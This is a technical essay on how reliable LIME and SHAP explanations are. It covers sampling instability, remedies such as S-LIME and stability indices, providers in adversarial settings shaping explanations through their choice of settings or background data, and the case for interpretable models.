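The simplest remedy is to increase the sample size, which requires more predictions from the black-box model. Gruber also recommends running LIME several times and averaging the results. If a weight has a standard deviation of 0.2 across runs, the average of 25 runs has a standard deviation of 0.04. The user can also see from the separate runs how much each weight varies. But averaging does not remove the bias caused by the penalty. In the top row of the table, the average would converge to about a quarter of the true slope.

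*S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) uses a statistical test to choose the sample size. At each step, Lasso adds the feature most strongly correlated with what the surrogate does not yet explain. S-LIME tests whether the top two candidates would keep their order in a new sample. If the result is too uncertain, it calculates how many samples it needs and starts again with that many. For example, if 1,000 samples give a p-value of 0.20 and the user requires 0.05, S-LIME would draw about 3,800.

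They ran both methods 20 times on a random forest's classification of a tumor and on a neural network's prediction of a hospital patient's sepsis risk. The Jaccard index in the table is the number of features that two runs share divided by the number that appear in either, so 1 means the runs selected the same features.

| Features compared | Tumor, LIME | Tumor, S-LIME | Sepsis, LIME | Sepsis, S-LIME |
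|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Top 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Top 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Top 4 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| Top 5 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 1.00 |

LIME used 1,000 samples, while S-LIME could draw up to 10,000 for the tumor and 100,000 for the patient. The sepsis model had 600 inputs (25 measurements at each of 24 hours), so there were many candidates for the five places. S-LIME needs an upper limit because two features can matter equally, and then no number of samples will settle which ranks higher. In the tumor example, the candidates for fifth place were two features with similar local effects.

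GLIME changes how LIME draws samples. One version builds the kernel into the sampling, so it draws close variants of an image more often and weights every sample equally. With unlimited samples, it gives the same explanation as LIME. Tan and colleagues compared the top 20 superpixels across ten random seeds for 100 photographs. At a kernel width of 0.25, LIME had a Jaccard index of about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples, while GLIME was stable with 200 to 400.

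The result for this version is less impressive than it looks, since the runs could agree simply because every sample was the original photograph. Under the paper's formula, the probability of keeping each superpixel at this width is 1/(1 + e⁻¹⁶). With 20 superpixels and 400 samples, fewer than one run in a thousand would contain any altered image. GLIME also needed fewer samples than LIME at larger widths, where this doubt does not arise.

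*Green LIME* removes most of the randomness from the sampling. It uses the statistical theory of experimental design to calculate which points give the most information about the surrogate's coefficients, then samples close to them. With one feature, there are two such points, one on each side of the instance. In a test on a smooth curve with only ten samples per explanation, its average error was lower than LIME's at 10 of 11 instances, with the exception at the edge of the data. The method assumes that the user has already chosen a suitable kernel width.

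### Measuring agreement between runs

*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) proposes two scores from 0 to 100 for how well repeated runs agree. The Variables Stability Index is the average share of selected features that two runs have in common. If each run selects seven features and two runs share five, that pair scores 71. The Coefficients Stability Index uses a 95% confidence interval for each coefficient in each run and measures how often the intervals for the same feature overlap.

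They tried the indices on a loan-default model built from Italian credit data, with ten runs per explanation. One setting gave consistent explanations for a reliable borrower, while a poor choice of kernel width and penalty gave a different explanation on each run. Calculating both indices took less than 12 seconds on a laptop.

However, it is easy to get a high coefficient index even when LIME uses few samples, because noisier coefficients have wider intervals. If the intervals are accurate and similar in width, they overlap more than 99% of the time. A low score is a clear warning, but a high score does not mean that the coefficients are close together, so it is safer to check their spread across runs as well.

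### Agreement on a wrong answer

None of these remedies can identify the right neighborhood. Zhou and colleagues say they control only the variation from sampling and leave the choice of parameters to the practitioner. They also doubt that a linear surrogate with a few features suits their sepsis model, even though S-LIME made the model's explanations almost perfectly repeatable. Visani and colleagues likewise warn that explanations may agree with each other and still not be close to the model.

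*Green LIME* reports that the error rose with the sample size in some tests, and attributes this to a poorly chosen neighborhood. LIME always includes the instance being explained among its samples. As the number of other samples grows, this one point does less to keep the surrogate close to the model's prediction for that instance.

Zhang and colleagues used artificial data to show how this can mislead a user. They divided the data into six regions, and three of the eight features determined the outcome in each. In several regions, LIME mostly selected the features that separate the regions instead of those that determine the outcome within them. When they reduced the spread of the samples to a tenth for one region, LIME selected the right features. Drawing more samples at the original spread would only have made LIME select the wrong features more consistently.

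## Deciding how far to rely on the explanation

A LIME explanation can pass every stability check and still mislead, because the person who supplies it may intend to deceive. In *LIME*, Molnar objects that a data scientist can manipulate explanations to hide a model's biases, which makes the explanations harder to trust. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) showed that someone could deploy a highly discriminatory model whose LIME and SHAP explanations look harmless. Researchers have proposed defenses, for example in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, but a reader who receives only a finished explanation cannot run them.

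### Who might be misled

The objection applies mainly to regulators, customers and courts, who often depend on an explanation from the party whose decision they are questioning. Developers who check their own models have little reason to deceive themselves, so it hardly applies to them.

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) build their argument on this difference. They call a context cooperative when everyone involved wants the most useful explanation, as in debugging or scientific research. In an adversarial context, the parties' interests conflict. For example, a bank that has to explain why it rejected a loan knows that the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the decision, so it benefits from giving an explanation that offers no grounds for a challenge.

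The bank can get such an explanation without tampering with anything, by choosing among several respectable methods. Bordt and colleagues used four methods to explain an income model's prediction for one person. SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to the person's age, while DiCE, which looks for changes to the input that would reverse the prediction, put most weight on capital gains.

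The bank can also choose the model. On diabetes patient data, a linear model and a random forest had similar accuracy (71% and 74%) and agreed on 94% of predictions. Even when the two models agreed on a patient, their SHAP explanations could differ. An outside examiner would struggle to argue that either model was an improper choice.

Bordt and colleagues took their examples from the first few cases in each test set, so they did not have to search long for disagreement. But they did not measure how often the differences are large enough to affect a dispute.

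An honest provider influences the answer too, because the choice of kernel width alone can turn a positive effect into a negative one.

### What to ask for

A reader of someone else's LIME explanation can limit this freedom by asking for:

- The settings, with evidence that the provider fixed them before seeing any explanation. They include the kernel width, the number of features K, the binning and the number of samples.
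- The explanation at several widths across a range agreed in advance.
- All repeated runs. Suppose gender appears in 80% of runs. A provider who makes ten runs has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of getting at least one without it, and could then show only that one.
- Local fidelity on fresh samples. With 30 equally weighted samples and ten features, a linear regression reaches an average R² of about 0.34 on pure noise, so a score from the samples that LIME used for the fit can be flattering.

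*To trust or not to trust an explanation* presents LEAF, a Python framework that calculates local fidelity and other measures for both LIME and SHAP. A shared definition of each measure makes it harder for providers to pick one that favors them.

These requests reveal selective reporting and unstable results, but they cannot rule out a model that its owner has designed to mislead. Bordt and colleagues therefore call the explanations useless to examiners who can query the model, and advise them to test the model directly instead. For example, an examiner could compare approval rates for men and women on data the examiner has chosen.

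A rejected applicant could not learn from approval rates alone what counted against her. But an examiner with access to the model could, without a surrogate, resubmit her application with a higher income or less debt and see whether the decision changes. The advice therefore also works for many questions about a single case. Its main limitation is that applicants seldom have this access.

### Molnar's preference for SHAP

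Molnar has been harsher about LIME outside his book. According to a repost of a thread he wrote in October 2023, he called the neighborhood problem a "deal-breaker" and preferred SHAP because of that problem and because SHAP has firmer theory and better software.

SHAP divides the gap between a prediction and the average prediction among the features. Suppose a model's average predicted default risk is 20%. The predicted risk is 30% with only one applicant's income filled in, 50% with only her debts filled in, and 70% with both. Income adds 10 points if it is filled in first and 20 if it is filled in second, so its Shapley value is the average, 15. Debts add 30 or 40 points, so their value is 35. The two values add up to the full gap of 50 points.

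KernelSHAP, a common version of the method, fits a weighted linear model, as LIME does. Slack and colleagues explain that LIME sets its weights heuristically, while KernelSHAP derives them from game theory to guarantee that the explanations have certain properties. Users therefore don't have to choose a kernel width, which supports Molnar's first two reasons.

The theory is less of an advantage in practice. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) notes that exact Shapley values require predictions for every combination of features, which is impractical for all but the simplest models. With 20 features, there are more than a million combinations. The software therefore relies on random samples, so SHAP explanations can vary even when the model and instance stay the same.

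The evidence Molnar cites for his other two objections to LIME does not favor SHAP. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that both methods can give unstable explanations, and Slack and colleagues' result also applies to both. Better software is a good practical reason to prefer SHAP, but it does not make an explanation more accurate. The case for SHAP therefore depends mostly on the neighborhood problem.

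### SHAP's own free choice

To calculate the prediction with only some features filled in, SHAP takes the missing values from a set of background data that the user has to choose. Molnar discussed this in an April 2025 newsletter post, "SHAP Interpretations Depend on Background Data — Here's Why".

How much a player's height contributes to a prediction depends on whom he is compared with. For a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between the instance's value and the background average. Suppose a model of basketball skill adds half a point per centimeter, and a player is 200 cm tall. His height contributes 12.5 points when the background is a general population averaging 175 cm, but only half a point when it is professionals averaging 199 cm.

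Bordt and colleagues built an example with two groups of people. Changing the background data from one group to the whole data set moved almost all the attribution from one feature to the other. They count the choice of background data as another way for a provider to influence the explanation. They describe LIME as relying only on the model's decision boundary, but its samples for tables also depend on the training data.

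The sign of a SHAP value can also change with the background data. On Molnar's curve, the prediction at x = 1.6 is 8.27 and the average over all the data is 4.88. Because the model has only one feature, that feature's SHAP value is the whole difference, +3.40. If the background contains only cases with x between 1 and 1.5, the average rises to 8.67 and the SHAP value becomes −0.40.

The value of +3.40 is correct as a comparison with the average case, but it does not mean that a higher x would raise the prediction. The curve is already falling at 1.6. With the usual background, SHAP explains a single prediction by comparing the instance with cases from the whole data set. It therefore avoids the neighborhood problem, but it is not local in the sense that LIME is meant to be.

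Background data are still easier to justify than a kernel width. A bank can say that it compared an applicant with all applicants, or with those it approved, and the applicant can understand and dispute that choice. Few people could understand or dispute LIME's default kernel width. Molnar's preference is reasonable when the question is why a prediction differs from the predictions for a recognizable group.

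Molnar acknowledges that SHAP has problems too. *Interpreting Machine Learning Models With SHAP* has separate chapters on the method's limitations, background data and "The Correlation Problem". Correlated features can cause the same trouble for SHAP as for LIME, because filling in missing values from other cases can produce combinations that hardly ever occur.

### Tests with known answers

The comparison can also be made on models simple enough that the right answer is known. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues, 2021) uses logistic regression and naive Bayes, a classifier that treats the features as independent within each class. On the log-odds scale, both models add up one term per feature. In logistic regression, the term is the feature's weight times its value. Rahnama and colleagues took these terms as the true importance scores.

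They tested LIME, SHAP and Local Permutation Importance (LPI), which comes from a 2018 paper that Molnar co-wrote. LPI replaces one feature's value with values from other cases and averages the change in the prediction. Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues repeated the test in *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?* (2023), using the same 20 classification data sets and adding 20 regression data sets. The table shows how well each method ranked the features. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means no relation to the true one.

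| Model and year of test | LIME | SHAP | LPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 2021 | 0.497 | 0.396 | 0.550 |
| Naive Bayes, 2021 | 0.552 | 0.401 | 0.629 |
| Logistic regression, 2023 | 0.258 | 0.212 | 0.237 |
| Naive Bayes, 2023 | 0.137 | 0.228 | 0.115 |
| Linear regression, 2023 | 0.885 | 0.920 | 0.677 |

In 2021, LIME was the most accurate of the three on two other measures, cosine and Euclidean similarity, which compare the sizes of the scores as well as their order. It was also the most sensitive to changes in the input. For logistic regression, its local Lipschitz estimate was 2.17, compared with 0.17 for SHAP. This suggests SHAP may be more stable after all, although the test used only three noisy copies of each instance, and many were not close neighbors because the noise had a standard deviation of 1.

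LIME lost its lead in accuracy when details of the test changed. In the 2021 test, SHAP was ahead on all three accuracy measures for logistic regression when Rahnama and colleagues scaled the features in either of two other common ways. In 2023, SHAP was slightly ahead on cosine and Euclidean similarity even with the original scaling. LIME's ranking score for logistic regression also fell by almost half between the two studies, although they used the same data sets. A ranking that depends this much on such details is weak evidence for either method.

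The results also depend on how the right answer is defined. Suppose a logistic regression gives age a weight of 0.05 per year, and the population's average age is 40. For a 40-year-old, the "true" score is 0.05 × 40 = 2, but SHAP gives 0 because the person's age is average. Standardizing the numerical features removes this conflict by setting their averages to 0. The conflict remains for the columns of zeros and ones that encode categories, which may be one reason all three methods did worse on classification data with more categorical features.

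Even so, both methods scored low on classifiers, and the 2023 study concludes that their explanations of classifiers are not yet trustworthy enough for high-stakes decisions. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* also tested several methods, including LIME and SHAP, against known answers and found that all of them eventually assigned importance to the wrong features.

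### Replacing the black box

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models instead of black-box models with explanations attached. According to Rahnama and colleagues, her main reason is that explanations such as those from LIME and SHAP can be inaccurate. With a short decision tree or a small regression, the reader can follow the calculation that produced the prediction, without relying on a surrogate that could misrepresent it.

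A simple model can be only slightly less accurate than a complex one. On a standard German credit dataset, Bordt and colleagues got 76% of test cases right with boosted trees and 74% with logistic regression. Logistic regression therefore makes about 20 more errors per 1,000 applicants, but anyone can check its weights. The gap may be much larger for images or text, where simple models have more trouble.

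Bordt and colleagues come close to Rudin's position. They argue that if the law demands a strong form of explainability for high-risk systems, developers cannot build them with black-box models. They expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested this where the parties have opposed interests. A bank could still choose among several equally accurate regressions and publish the one with the least awkward weights.

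Molnar (2025) takes the other side in the introduction to his SHAP book, where he follows a section on "The limitations of inherently interpretable models" with one called "Model-agnostic interpretation is the answer". One argument for his position is that people often have to examine a model that someone else has built and will not replace. Rudin's proposal helps people commissioning a new model, but it doesn't help an applicant understand a decision already made with the current one.

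### The best case for keeping LIME

LIME remains useful for estimating how the prediction would change if the input changed a little, which a SHAP value like the +3.40 on Molnar's curve does not show. The user has to know what size of change matters and set the kernel width to match.

LIME can use features that the model never received, which also helps when the model's own features are hard to read. Molnar gives the example of a regression model trained on principal components, which are weighted mixtures of the answers to a survey. A SHAP value for such a mixture would mean little to most readers, while LIME can explain the prediction in terms of the original questions. He also points out that local surrogates benefit from long experience with simple models. A statistician who doubts a linear surrogate can inspect its residuals or fit a small tree instead.

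The case for relying on the explanation is strongest for developers who work with text, where Molnar's complaint about the neighborhood does not apply and nobody gains from a misleading answer. They can also test the explanation. If LIME names "Posting" as a reason for classifying a message as atheist, the developer can delete the word and run the classifier again.
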